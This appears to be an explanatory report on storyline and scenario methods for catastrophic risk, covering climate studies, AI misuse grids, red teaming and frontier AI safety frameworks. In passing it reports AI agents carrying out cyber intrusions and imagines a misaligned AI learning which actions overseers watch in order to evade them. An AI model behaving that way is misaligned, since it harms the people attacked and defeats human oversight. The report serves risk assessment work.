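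According to Jackson and colleagues, most current risk models are snapshots of one likely attack against one assumed set of defences. Real attackers and defenders respond to each other, during an attack and from one month to the next. Modellers could include these responses directly, but each one adds quantities that somebody has to guess. They could also use agent-based modelling, which simulates many individual attackers and defenders reacting to one another. A simpler option is to keep using snapshots but replace them often, although workshop participants doubted that the field had the resources to keep up.

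Safeguards can also limit switching if they protect a step that many routes share, because an attacker then has fewer ways around them. Removing the signal equipment from New York's subway tunnels similarly protected a step shared by many flood routes. This approach is less certain to work against routes the analyst left out, because the analyst can only check that the listed routes pass through the shared step.

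## Choosing a set of storylines and searching for missing ones

Analysts can cover more pathways to harm by choosing storylines that differ in the ways that matter most, then searching for pathways that none of them describes. The set has to stay small because someone has to build and test the chain of events in each storyline.

### Spanning the uncertainty with a few drivers

Climate models project drier Mediterranean winters but differ in how much drier, largely because their projected winds differ. Zappa and Shepherd (2017), in *Storylines of atmospheric circulation change for European regional climate impact assessment*, looked for the causes of these differences in 32 models. They tested three drivers, or large-scale changes far from the Mediterranean that can shift Europe's winds: warming of the upper air over the tropics, warming over the Arctic, and a change in the polar vortex, a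 ring of winds high above the Arctic.

The drivers had to vary independently, or some combinations would make no sense. At first they did not, because models that warmed a lot overall tended to warm a lot in both the tropics and the Arctic (a correlation of 0.7). When Zappa and Shepherd divided each driver by the model's global warming, the correlation fell to 0.04. They then fitted an equation to the models for each place on the map:

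change per degree of global warming = a + b × Arctic + c × tropics + d × vortex + remainder

Here a is the average change across the models. Each driver is the number of standard deviations by which a model differs from the average, and b, c and d measure how strongly the place responds to the drivers.

Mediterranean rainfall responded to the tropics and the vortex but hardly to the Arctic. Zappa and Shepherd therefore dropped the Arctic and combined high and low values of the other two drivers. They set each driver 1.26 standard deviations above or below its average, so all four combinations lie on the edge of a region that should contain 80% of the models.

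| | Weaker vortex | Stronger vortex |
|---|---|---|
| Less tropical warming | Least drying | Extra drying in Spain and Portugal |
| More tropical warming | Extra drying in the eastern Mediterranean | Most drying, about twice the average |

Only the vortex mattered for strong winds in central Europe, so two storylines were enough. Each added driver doubles the number of combinations, so it helps to drop any driver that has little effect on the harm in question.

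The extreme storylines differ widely. Zappa and Shepherd estimated how much warming would reduce rainfall by 0.08 millimetres a day, roughly the point at which the change would stand out from natural trends. It takes 1.3 °C above the 1960–1990 average in the average model, less than 1 °C in the driest storyline and more than 3 °C in the mildest. The difference in rainfall change between the driest and mildest storylines grows with warming, and their figures imply that at 3 °C above the same baseline it equals the reduction caused by about 3.6 °C of warming in the average model.

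The four storylines still cover only part of the uncertainty, because the drivers explain about 40% of the differences between the models' rainfall changes. Zappa and Shepherd also left out two models as outliers. One had no extra warming in the Arctic, possibly because the Atlantic Ocean's circulation had weakened severely. Including both models did not change the storylines much, but a planner worried about the Atlantic circulation would need a separate storyline for it.

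The University of Reading's *Storylines of regional climate change* recommends treating the four storylines as equally plausible until there is enough evidence or understanding to discard one. In a talk seven years after the original study, Shepherd (2024) still thought any of them could be true. Elsewhere, researchers have begun to narrow the choice. In *Explaining and predicting the Southern Hemisphere Eddy Driven Jet*, Mindlin, Shepherd and colleagues (2025) treated each storyline of the southern jet stream as a hypothesis about the trends observed since 1950. The tropics had warmed at the low end of the models' range, which counts against the storylines with strong tropical warming.

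### Grids for AI misuse

Nobody has 32 independent models of AI misuse to fit such an equation to, so analysts choose the factors by judgement. Murray and colleagues classify cyberattacks by actor, target and vector (the type of attack), which gives 560 combinations. To choose their nine scenarios, they remove unrealistic combinations, favour those that have been common in the past, and add a few in which AI might make something new possible. They then check the choice with cybersecurity experts.

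A small invented grid shows how the selection works for attacks that shut down a victim's computers.

| Attacker | Small business | Power company |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Keep: AI could make such attacks much more common | Drop: amateurs have lacked the skill |
| Criminal group | Keep: there is a long record of ransom attacks | Keep: attacks are rarer but do more damage |
| State | Drop: a state has little to gain | Keep: a state has both the skill and a motive |

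An analyst relying on past experience would drop the storyline in which an amateur attacks a power company, because amateurs lack the skill, but a frontier model might supply that skill. Selecting storylines this way can therefore remove the cases where uplift would be greatest.

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues acknowledged a bias towards familiar scenarios, but thought it might be justified for the next 12 months because new kinds of attack were probably a small part of the risk. Experts had suggested to them that an AI agent might itself be the attacker. Seven months after the paper, OpenAI disclosed that this had happened at Hugging Face. The paper's list of actors, which runs from hobbyists to states, had no category for an AI agent, though the incident does not show that the paper underestimated the total harm.

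Pathways can also be missing within a scenario. Suppose an attacker can get in by two independent pathways, one with a 20% chance of success and the other with a 10% chance. The chance that at least one works is 28% (1 − 0.8 × 0.9). Modellers can add a "leak" term for pathways they have not listed, and a leak of 5% would raise the total to about 32%. Murray and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity.

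The attacks in this grid could all happen in the same year, so an analyst can add up their expected harm, provided that they do not overlap. The Mediterranean storylines, by contrast, are rival answers to one question, so at most one can be right. To span the uncertainty as Zappa and Shepherd did, the analyst would take one attack and combine the possible answers to two open questions about it, such as whether AI help with planning carries over to laboratory work and whether the developer's safeguards hold. This gives four storylines of the same attack.

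### Starting from the AI system or the kind of harm

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start from the AI system instead of the attacker. They divide its "aspects" into capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances (such as internet access) and the parts of society or nature it could harm. The assessor takes one aspect at a time, supposes it reaches the highest plausible level while the others stay fixed, and asks what harm becomes possible. The assessor considers harm from both the system's mistakes and its successes.

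Changing one aspect at a time would miss harms that arise only when several aspects combine, so assessors also examine pairs. Larger combinations soon become too numerous to examine, since a system with 50 aspects has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. For groups of three or more, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend brainstorming and using lists of known threats. Murray and colleagues describe the resulting choice of scenarios as systematic but potentially overwhelming.

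Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, classifies the risk itself along seven dimensions. The row for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons looks like this:

| Dimension | Chin's classification | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Intentional | Unintentional |
| Competency | The AI succeeds at something harmful | The AI fails |
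| Entity | Humans | AI, or humans and AI together |
| Polarity | One AI agent | Several interacting agents |
| Linearity | A direct chain of causes | Feedback and cascades |
| Reach | Harm stays with those involved | Harm spills over to others |
| Order | Direct effects | Effects of the effects |

An analyst can search for gaps by changing one entry in the table at a time. Changing the intent, for example, gives a laboratory accident during legitimate research, and changing the polarity gives an attacker who combines several AI models. The table allows 192 combinations, and Chin examines six broad risks. The classifications are open to dispute. Chin lists the reach of these weapons as limited to those involved, for instance, but an epidemic would mostly kill people who had nothing to do with its release.

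| Scheme | Pathways it helps analysts find | Pathways they may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues: actor, target, vector | Familiar attacks that AI makes more frequent or damaging | Harm without an attacker, and attacks with no precedent |
| Wisakanto and colleagues: system aspects | Accidents, and harm from two aspects together | Larger combinations, and differences between attackers |
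| Chin: seven dimensions | Whole kinds of harm absent from the set | Different routes within one kind |

Before the theft from Binance, an analyst with the actor grid could have listed a state-backed theft from a financial company without thinking of the company's own AI tool as a route. Listing what the tool could access, as Wisakanto and colleagues' scheme requires, would have made that route easier to notice. But this is much easier to say after the theft, and it does not show that an analyst would have picked this route out of hundreds.

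### Working back and making near misses worse

Working back from a harm helps to build a single chain, and Wisakanto and colleagues also use it to find chains missing from a set. Suppose the harm is a week-long power cut. An analyst who starts from an AI model's hacking skill might think only of an outside attack, while one who starts from the power cut might also think of a faulty AI system that the power company had installed itself. A cause found only by working backward points to a gap in the set, but the method can't find routes to a harm that nobody has listed.

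Another way to find missing storylines is to ask how a past event could have been worse. Psychologists call a worse alternative like this a downward counterfactual. Woo (2019), in *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events*, recommends making each event in a historical catalogue slightly worse, and repeating this until it leads to disasters that the catalogue lacks.

It is hard to keep the changes plausible. *A framework for building climate storylines based on downward counterfactuals* (Ciullo, Martius and colleagues, 2021) uses old weather forecasts to do this. Forecasters run a model many times from slightly different starting points, so each past storm has a set of tracks it could physically have taken. For example, Hurricane Irma could have struck Miami as a Category 4 storm in 2017 if its track had been less westerly.

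Ciullo and colleagues' method has three steps:

1. The analyst calculates the damage from every forecast version of every storm.
2. The analyst and the people affected choose the versions that would put the system under most strain. They combine these into storylines, using only one version of each storm.
3. The analyst estimates how future changes in climate, the economy and policy would alter the damage.

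One study tried the method on the European Union Solidarity Fund, which helps member states after disasters. Between 2002 and 2018 the fund made only two payments for tropical cyclones, both small, so its record gave little sign of a problem. The forecast versions showed that cyclones striking the EU's overseas islands could prevent the fund from recovering if large disasters hit mainland Europe at about the same time. Allowing for future changes, the fund might need up to 90% more capital. The study was only a demonstration, and nobody from the affected regions helped choose the storylines.

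Small changes to a moderate simulated event can also turn it into a severe one, a technique that Finkel and O'Gorman (2026) study in *Boosting Ensembles for Statistics of Tails at Conditionally Optimal Advance Split Times*. *Downward counterfactual analysis of multi-risk cascades* extends the search to natural disasters made worse by human factors, for which no databases exist.

An analyst could also imagine worse versions of the intrusions by Claude models, which Anthropic discovered only after OpenAI's disclosure. In a slightly worse version, nobody looks for the intrusions and they continue, and in a still worse one, the models break into a hospital's system. No collection of forecasts shows which of these changes is plausible, so the analyst has to support each with a precedent or a mechanism. This method also produces only storylines close to events that have already happened. Woo warns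 against relying too heavily on the historical record, and the record of AI near misses is short.

### Outside teams and AI systems

People who built a set of storylines are unlikely to notice what is missing, so they can ask an outside team to look for a credible route to the harm that no storyline covers. AI developers use similar "red teams", who try to make a model do something dangerous. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) points out that the testers' imagination limits what such teams find. It discusses a RAND exercise in which researchers played attackers planning a biological attack, and access to a language model made little difference to their plans. Carpenter and colleagues ask whether the same teams would later have settled on a deadlier plan. A team that finds no missing storyline may have run out of time or ideas.

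AI systems can generate scenarios much faster than people can. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend using language models for this and having people select from the results. However, a language model may produce many versions of stories that are common in its training data, so a long list may have little variety. To check coverage, an analyst can remove some known pathways from the set and count how many the AI system, or an outside team, recovers. Recent incidents make the best tests, because older ones may be in the model's training data. Even then, recovering known pathways is easier than finding new ones.

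### Dark Speculation

Carpenter and colleagues propose making the search for missing storylines a permanent routine, modelled on an exercise that the US terrorism insurance programme runs for insurers. In one scenario, insurers have to estimate the losses from a kind of attack that has never happened, in which a car bomb spreads radioactive material through central Atlanta. The description specifies the street corner, the hour and the wind.

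The proposal applies this to AI and asks for probabilities as well as losses. It works as follows:

1. An agency, which could be a government body, a charity or an insurer, writes a detailed narrative of one catastrophe.
2. A separate group of underwriters, whose profession is pricing risks for insurers, estimates its probability and the losses it would cause.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for events that have really happened.
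4. The agency combines the two sets of estimates for decision-makers.
5. It publishes the narrative and the new estimates.
6. It writes another narrative and repeats the process.

The narrative sets out the events in order and what each person and machine involved does. Ideally, it also includes a point where a different action would have prevented the loss, which shows defenders where to intervene. But an attacker could learn from a published narrative. Carpenter and colleagues add that a misaligned AI system could learn which actions people are watching for and choose others, so they suggest keeping some narratives private.

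The statistical model divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Catastrophes of each type arrive at random at a constant average rate, and each causes a loss of random size. The estimate is

expected annual loss = (rate × average loss) for observed events + (rate × average loss) for imagined events

Suppose an observed type of disaster happens once in 20 years and costs $2 billion, or $100 million a year on average. Underwriters think an imagined type would happen once in 200 years and cost $40 billion, which adds $200 million a year. The total expected loss is then $300 million a year. An analyst who relied on history and gave the imagined type only a quarter of its proper weight would estimate $150 million.

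Carpenter and colleagues prove only that an analyst who does not speculate will estimate a lower risk than they do, because a sum of risks is smaller when part of it is missing. Whether their estimate is closer to the truth depends on the underwriters. The model allows for errors in the estimated losses but assumes that they average out to zero. The forecasters in Istanbul gave a higher probability to the more detailed story about Poland, which is a reason to doubt that detailed narratives produce unbiased estimates.

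Separating writers from underwriters is meant to keep the estimates sober. Carpenter and colleagues show that the separation helps if underwriters become more sceptical as the narratives become more extreme, but they assume that underwriters behave this way. Detailed narratives create another problem, because an attack at a particular corner at 11 o'clock on a particular Tuesday has almost no chance of happening exactly as described. The underwriters have to decide which wider class of attacks each narrative represents, and if two of these classes overlap, they would count the same risk twice.

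The estimate leaves out catastrophes that nobody has imagined. Each new narrative is supposed to remove one catastrophe from this group, but the model does not estimate the risk that remains. Kaplan and Garrick's list does include an entry for this remaining risk, and an analyst must assign it a probability. Carpenter and colleagues recognise that people who have written many narratives may become overconfident and underestimate what they have still not thought of.

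### When to stop

Woo (2022) recalls in *Reimagining the History of Extreme Events* that Nassim Taleb, who popularised the term "black swan" for disasters that take people by surprise, doubted that any algorithm could find them. There is also no agreed test for whether a set of storylines is complete, so analysts have to decide when further searching is no longer worth the effort.

Carpenter and colleagues treat this as a question of cost and benefit. The agency should run another round as long as

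cost of writing + cost of underwriting ≤ value of a better estimate + value of new defences + value of keeping options open

If a round costs $300,000 and recent ones each led to improvements worth about $1 million, the agency should continue. But past rounds are an uncertain guide to the benefit of the next, which depends on what nobody has imagined yet. Returns may fall as narratives of one kind of attack begin to repeat the same lessons, then rise again when a new AI model makes another kind possible. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the best policy might be never to stop.

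Analysts can also track how many new pathways they find in each round. If they find eight, five, one and then none, their method has probably found most of what it can. They should then try a different method or team, because a group that keeps working in the same way may run out of ideas while other pathways remain.

Two teams working separately allow a rough estimate of how much is missing. Ecologists estimate an animal population by catching animals on two occasions and counting how many they catch both times. For pathways, the same formula is

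estimated total = (number found by team 1 × number found by team 2) / number found by both

Suppose one team finds 12 missing pathways, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The estimated total is 20. The teams have found 16 different pathways, so about four remain. If only two were on both lists, the estimate would be 60, with 40 still to find.

The formula assumes that every pathway is equally easy to find and that the teams think independently. But both teams tend to find the obvious pathways and share some blind spots, so the formula usually underestimates the number of missing pathways. A high estimate is therefore a good reason to keep searching, but a low one is only weak evidence that the set is nearly complete. The formula also counts a trivial pathway the same as a catastrophic one, so the analyst should check whether the latest discoveries would change which safeguard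 to choose. If they would, it is too early to stop searching, even if the number of discoveries is falling.

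## What decisions a storyline can support, and how to report one

Storylines suit decisions that depend on what would happen in particular circumstances. For example, a storyline of an attack can help a hospital choose between two backup systems by comparing how quickly each would recover. Storylines are less suited to a regulator's decision about whether an AI model is safe to release, which depends on the overall risk.

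*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides risk management into stages. An organisation first sets criteria for how much risk it will accept, then identifies and analyses the risks, and then compares the results with its criteria. A storyline is part of the analysis, so the organisation still has to decide how much harm it would tolerate.

### Matching the decision to the evidence

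| Decision | What the decision-maker needs to know | Is a storyline enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Does this safeguard have a weakness? | Whether it fails in some plausible case | Yes if it fails; if it holds, only for that case |
| Which step should we protect? | Which steps the harm depends on, and whether there is a way around them | Often |
| Which of two measures is better? | What each does under the same conditions | Yes, if both act on the same pathways |
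| When should we review the plan? | What would be visible before the harm | Yes, if the sign comes early enough |
| How much should we spend? | How often the conditions occur | Only with at least a rough probability |
| Is the risk below a limit? | An upper bound on the overall risk | No |

Planners in the Upper Colorado basin used storylines to test a legal measure meant to help the region adapt. They ran their water supply model with and without the measure to see how much it would reduce shortages. Insurers similarly take a model built to produce probabilities and run it on one past storm, sometimes altered, to see what a client would lose. In both cases a bad result is more informative than a good one. For example, failing in one plausible storm is enough to show that a flood gate has a weakness, but holding in that storm doesn't rule out failure in another.

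A storyline can also show where to intervene. When an attack needs several steps in a row, halving the chance of any one of them halves the chance of the whole attack. The best step to protect is usually the one where the budget buys the largest proportional cut, as long as attackers can't find a substitute for that step. Spending on the step that attackers pass most easily can therefore be a poor use of money. Taking ten percentage points off a 90% success rate makes the attack about 11% less likely, while taking ten points off a 20% success rate makes it 50% less likely.

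A warning sign has to leave time to act. If attackers could cause the harm three months after the sign appears, and a new defence takes a year to build, defenders need a sign from earlier in the chain of events.

Storylines alone cannot show that a system is safe, because that requires an upper bound on the risk, including the risk from pathways the storylines omit. One way to get an upper bound is to find a step that every pathway must pass through. For example, if a bank can release money only with a key kept in one vault, the chance of a theft can't be higher than the chance that somebody gets the key. The hard part is proving that nobody can take the money without the key.

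### Hurricane Sandy

The flood studies influenced one decision in New York but did not lead the city to protect the new South Ferry station, although it stood beside the old one at almost the same height above the sea. Sandy flooded the new station, which stayed closed until 2017. Shepherd and colleagues report that restoring it cost about as much as the $550 million spent on building it.

The studies had more effect on the transit staff who removed the signal equipment just before the storm. The claim that removing it got most of the subway running in a week instead of a month is a judgement, because nobody can observe the same storm with the equipment left in place.

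Shepherd and colleagues attribute the contrast to people's neglect of disasters that nobody remembers, but the two decisions also needed different evidence. When the staff moved the signals, forecasters were already predicting the storm, so the conditions in the studies were about to occur. Moving the signals was also cheap. The station's planners would have needed to know how likely such a flood was over the station's lifetime, and they could not have learned that from studies of particular storms.

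A break-even calculation can partly fill this gap. Flood protection that cost $50 million and saved the full $550 million would have been worth building if the chance of such a flood over the station's life was more than 50/550, or about 9%. For a station that lasts 50 years, that threshold corresponds to a flood about once every 525 years on average. The planner then has to judge only whether such floods are more common than that. This calculation ignores interest, which would raise the threshold, and the years of disruption, which would lower it.

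### The Dutch delta programme

Dutch planners use new storylines as a reason to review their defences. The Delta Commission wanted to know how far the sea might eventually rise under extreme warming. Researchers divided the rise into its components and wrote a plausible account of how each might develop, using climate models, observations, evidence from prehistoric climates and expert judgement. They set out each source so that others could challenge and revise it.

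Le Bars and colleagues later used a similar method and projected an even larger rise. In response, the Delta Programme commissioned a study of what their projections would mean for the country's safety.

The programme did not need a probability to take this step, because a study costs far less than raising the dikes. Raising them would be a different decision, and Shepherd and colleagues do not report that the new projections led to changes in the defences. They call the approach "adaptive delta management" and stress that it depends on the country's ability to monitor and absorb new evidence. A city that commissions one set of storylines and never revisits them lacks this monitoring.

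### Legal requirements for AI companies

Developers of frontier models now have legal reasons to write scenarios, but the law leaves much of the method to them. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risks", meaning harms on a large scale. A company can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice. Signatories agree to develop scenarios for the systemic risks they identify, and to model and estimate those risks. The code calls for "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it does not define them and that experts do not agree on what they are. Companies could therefore disagree about whether a few careful storylines meet the standard or only a full probability model does.

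California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, a policy that describes how they manage catastrophic risks. The framework must cover models that a company uses only internally. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that the state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The threat of fines may discourage precise promises, such as rewriting storylines every six months, because a promise to review them "as appropriate" is almost impossible to break.

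Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, and none reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The scores depend partly on the researchers' judgement, and they cover what companies had written by 2025, which may differ from what they do. Still, a company has little basis for an upper bound on risk if it does not search for unknown risks, and it needs a set limit to judge whether that bound is acceptable.

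### Meta's "uniquely enable" test

Meta bases its framework on threat scenarios, which are much like storylines of misuse. In version 1.1, Meta (2025) listed catastrophic outcomes, described scenarios that could lead to them, and asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" any of those scenarios. A model that would do so met the "critical" threshold, and Meta would stop developing it if the company could not reduce the risk. The lower "high" threshold covered models that gave an attacker significant uplift without enabling a scenario. Meta would not release those models before reducing the risk.

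Meta argued that each scenario described an essential step toward the catastrophe. It reasoned that if a model did not uniquely enable that step, the step remained a barrier, so nobody could use the model to cause the catastrophe. This resembles the bank vault argument, but the conclusion does not follow.

A model can increase the risk by helping with everything except the essential part. Suppose 1% of would-be attackers can manage the essential part by themselves, and 10% of those can also do the rest, so 0.1% succeed. If a model gives no help with the essential part but raises the 10% to 50%, then 0.5% succeed, and the catastrophe is five times as likely even though the essential part still stops 99% of attackers.

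The word "uniquely" creates another gap. If two companies each release a model that can get an attacker past the barrier, neither model does so uniquely, but the barrier no longer stops the attacker. Each company could truthfully say that withholding its own model would make no difference. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and Stelling and colleagues raise the related concern that this could lower standards across the industry.

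The "high" threshold might not have applied to such a model. Meta defined it for models that do *not* enable a scenario, so a model that enables a scenario, but not uniquely, fits neither definition. Senior staff made the final assessment and might have restricted the model anyway. But Meta also excluded any outcome that people could already achieve with "existing tools and resources", which could include a rival's model.

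The choice of fixed conditions also let some models through. Meta's first cyber outcome was a fully automated attack on a large company with the best available security. A model that could only break into companies with ordinary security would not have qualified. An early commentary, *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, called the cyber thresholds very high.

In April 2026 Meta announced a new version of its framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). A model now reaches the "high" threshold if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to any threat scenario. "Uniquely enable" remains in only one part of the "critical" threshold. Meta now considers whether an outcome would be possible without general-purpose AI, so it can no longer excuse its own model by pointing to a rival's. The first cyber outcome now covers targets with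 typical security. Meta has also dropped the argument about the remaining barrier and added loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system.

These changes close most of the gaps, but the thresholds do not specify how much help is "substantial". Two assessors could agree that a model makes an attack 1.5 times as likely and still put the model in different categories. Meta also regards a model below the "high" threshold as "safe for broad deployment" without specific safeguards against the listed scenarios, though it admits in a footnote that it may not have anticipated every scenario.

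Meta describes its assessments as giving an upper bound on the risk before safeguards. Its staff test a model without safeguards and try to get the best performance out of it. This should show the most help the model could give in a listed scenario, but it can't put an upper bound on the risk from unlisted scenarios.

For loss of control, Meta comes closer to a true upper bound. It looks at a few control mechanisms that would have to fail first, such as the monitoring of AI systems in use, instead of trying to list every possible catastrophe. Meta found that many pathways pass through such a failure. If every pathway did, the chance of such a failure would be an upper bound on the chance of catastrophe.

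### Risk reports in 2026

Companies have begun to publish assessments under their revised frameworks. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) covers a model that reached the "high" threshold for chemical and biological risks before safeguards. Meta could not rule out that the model also reached this threshold for cyberattacks. It concluded that its safeguards brought both risks down to "moderate or lower", and released the model.

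The decision therefore rested on whether the safeguards were adequate, a question a storyline can help answer. In one of Meta's tests, attempts to get the model's help with catastrophic cyber misuse succeeded 3.9% of the time. Whether this is low enough depends on how often an attacker can try. If each attempt had an independent 3.9% chance, 20 attempts would give a 55% chance of at least one success. The real figure may be much lower, because some requests may fail every time and the deployed system has further safeguards, including measures against persistent misuse. A storyline would make the assumed number of attempts explicit.

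Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* described the original Muse Spark model's remaining risk as "acceptable". Stelling and colleagues criticise companies for using this word without measurable conditions, because outsiders then can't check whether a model meets the standard. In October Meta introduced more capable models in *Muse Wonder* (2026), so neither assessment covers its latest models.

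Anthropic addresses the problem of missing scenarios more directly in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). Its assessment of misalignment, the risk that models act against their developers' intentions, rests on eight main claims, including "Threat modeling is sufficient". Anthropic could be wrong about this, but stating it separately gives critics a specific claim to dispute. Anthropic also acknowledges that models might have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes.

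### A reporting template

A storyline report should begin with the decision it is meant to inform, so that readers can judge whether it offers the right kind of evidence. The following template uses an invented case in which a company is about to release a new AI model and is considering a filter that would block requests for help with attacks.

| Part of the report | Invented example |
|---|---|
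| Decision | Should the company add the filter before release? |
| Fixed conditions | A small criminal group with little money and modest skills, as they were before it had the model, makes one attempt to shut down a regional clinic with typical security |
| Varied factor | Access to the new model, compared with older models that anyone can already use |
| Link 1: the group gets into the clinic's network | 20% without access, 30% with it. Evidence: a small controlled trial on a practice network |
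| Link 2: once inside, it disables the systems the clinic depends on | 50% without access, 60% with it. Evidence: benchmarks and expert opinion only |
| Link 3: the backups then fail, and the clinic closes for a week | 40% in both cases. Evidence: reports of real incidents |
| Conditional estimate | 4% chance of closure without access, 7.2% with access and no filter, and 4.8% with a filter that works three times in four |
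| Omitted pathways | Extra attackers or attempts, other targets, a dishonest employee, the clinic's own AI tools, an AI agent acting without an attacker |
| Observations that would overturn it | A larger trial in which the new model helps no more than older ones; attackers getting past the filter in most attempts |
| Review date | 1 March 2027, or sooner after a serious incident or a major upgrade to the model |

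The first two estimates come from multiplying the probabilities of the three links: 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 4% and 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 7.2%. With the filter, a quarter of attempts still get the model's help, so the third estimate is 0.25 × 7.2% + 0.75 × 4% = 4.8%. Access adds 3.2 percentage points to the chance of closure, and the filter removes 2.4 of them.

The evidence for the second link is weak, so the analyst should check whether the decision depends on it. If the model gave no help at that step, the chance of closure with access would be 6% instead of 7.2%. The filter would still remove three-quarters of the increase, so the case for it does not depend on that link. Whether the filter works three times in four matters much more, and the company can test that before release.

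The same storyline can compare the filter with better backups. If clinics halved the failure rate of their backups, the chance of closure with access to the new model and no filter would be 3.6%, slightly lower than before the model existed. Better backups would also help against attackers who do not use AI, but the company does not control the clinics' backups. These figures don't establish that the release is safe, because they describe one attempt by one kind of group on one kind of target.

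People who quote the result should state its conditions in the same sentence: "If a group like this attacks a clinic like this once, access to the model raises the chance of a week-long closure from 4% to 7.2%." A headline that gave the risk of closure as 7.2% would present a conditional estimate as a forecast.

Misuse storylines can't be as open as the Dutch sea level study, since a detailed account could help an attacker. Meta, for example, does not publish the full steps of its threat scenarios. An organisation can describe only the stages publicly, as in the table, and give independent reviewers the rest. It should tell readers what kind of material it has removed, and why.

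A storyline's review date should depend on how quickly its evidence goes out of date. A storyline for a flood wall may last for years, but one for a frontier model may need replacing within months. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agreed with Anthropic that this model probably did not reach the CB-2 threshold for chemical and biological risk, but warned that the same level of testing would probably be too shallow for more powerful models. A company that reuses a storyline for its next model should therefore repeat the tests behind each link, even if nobody has found a mistake in the original.
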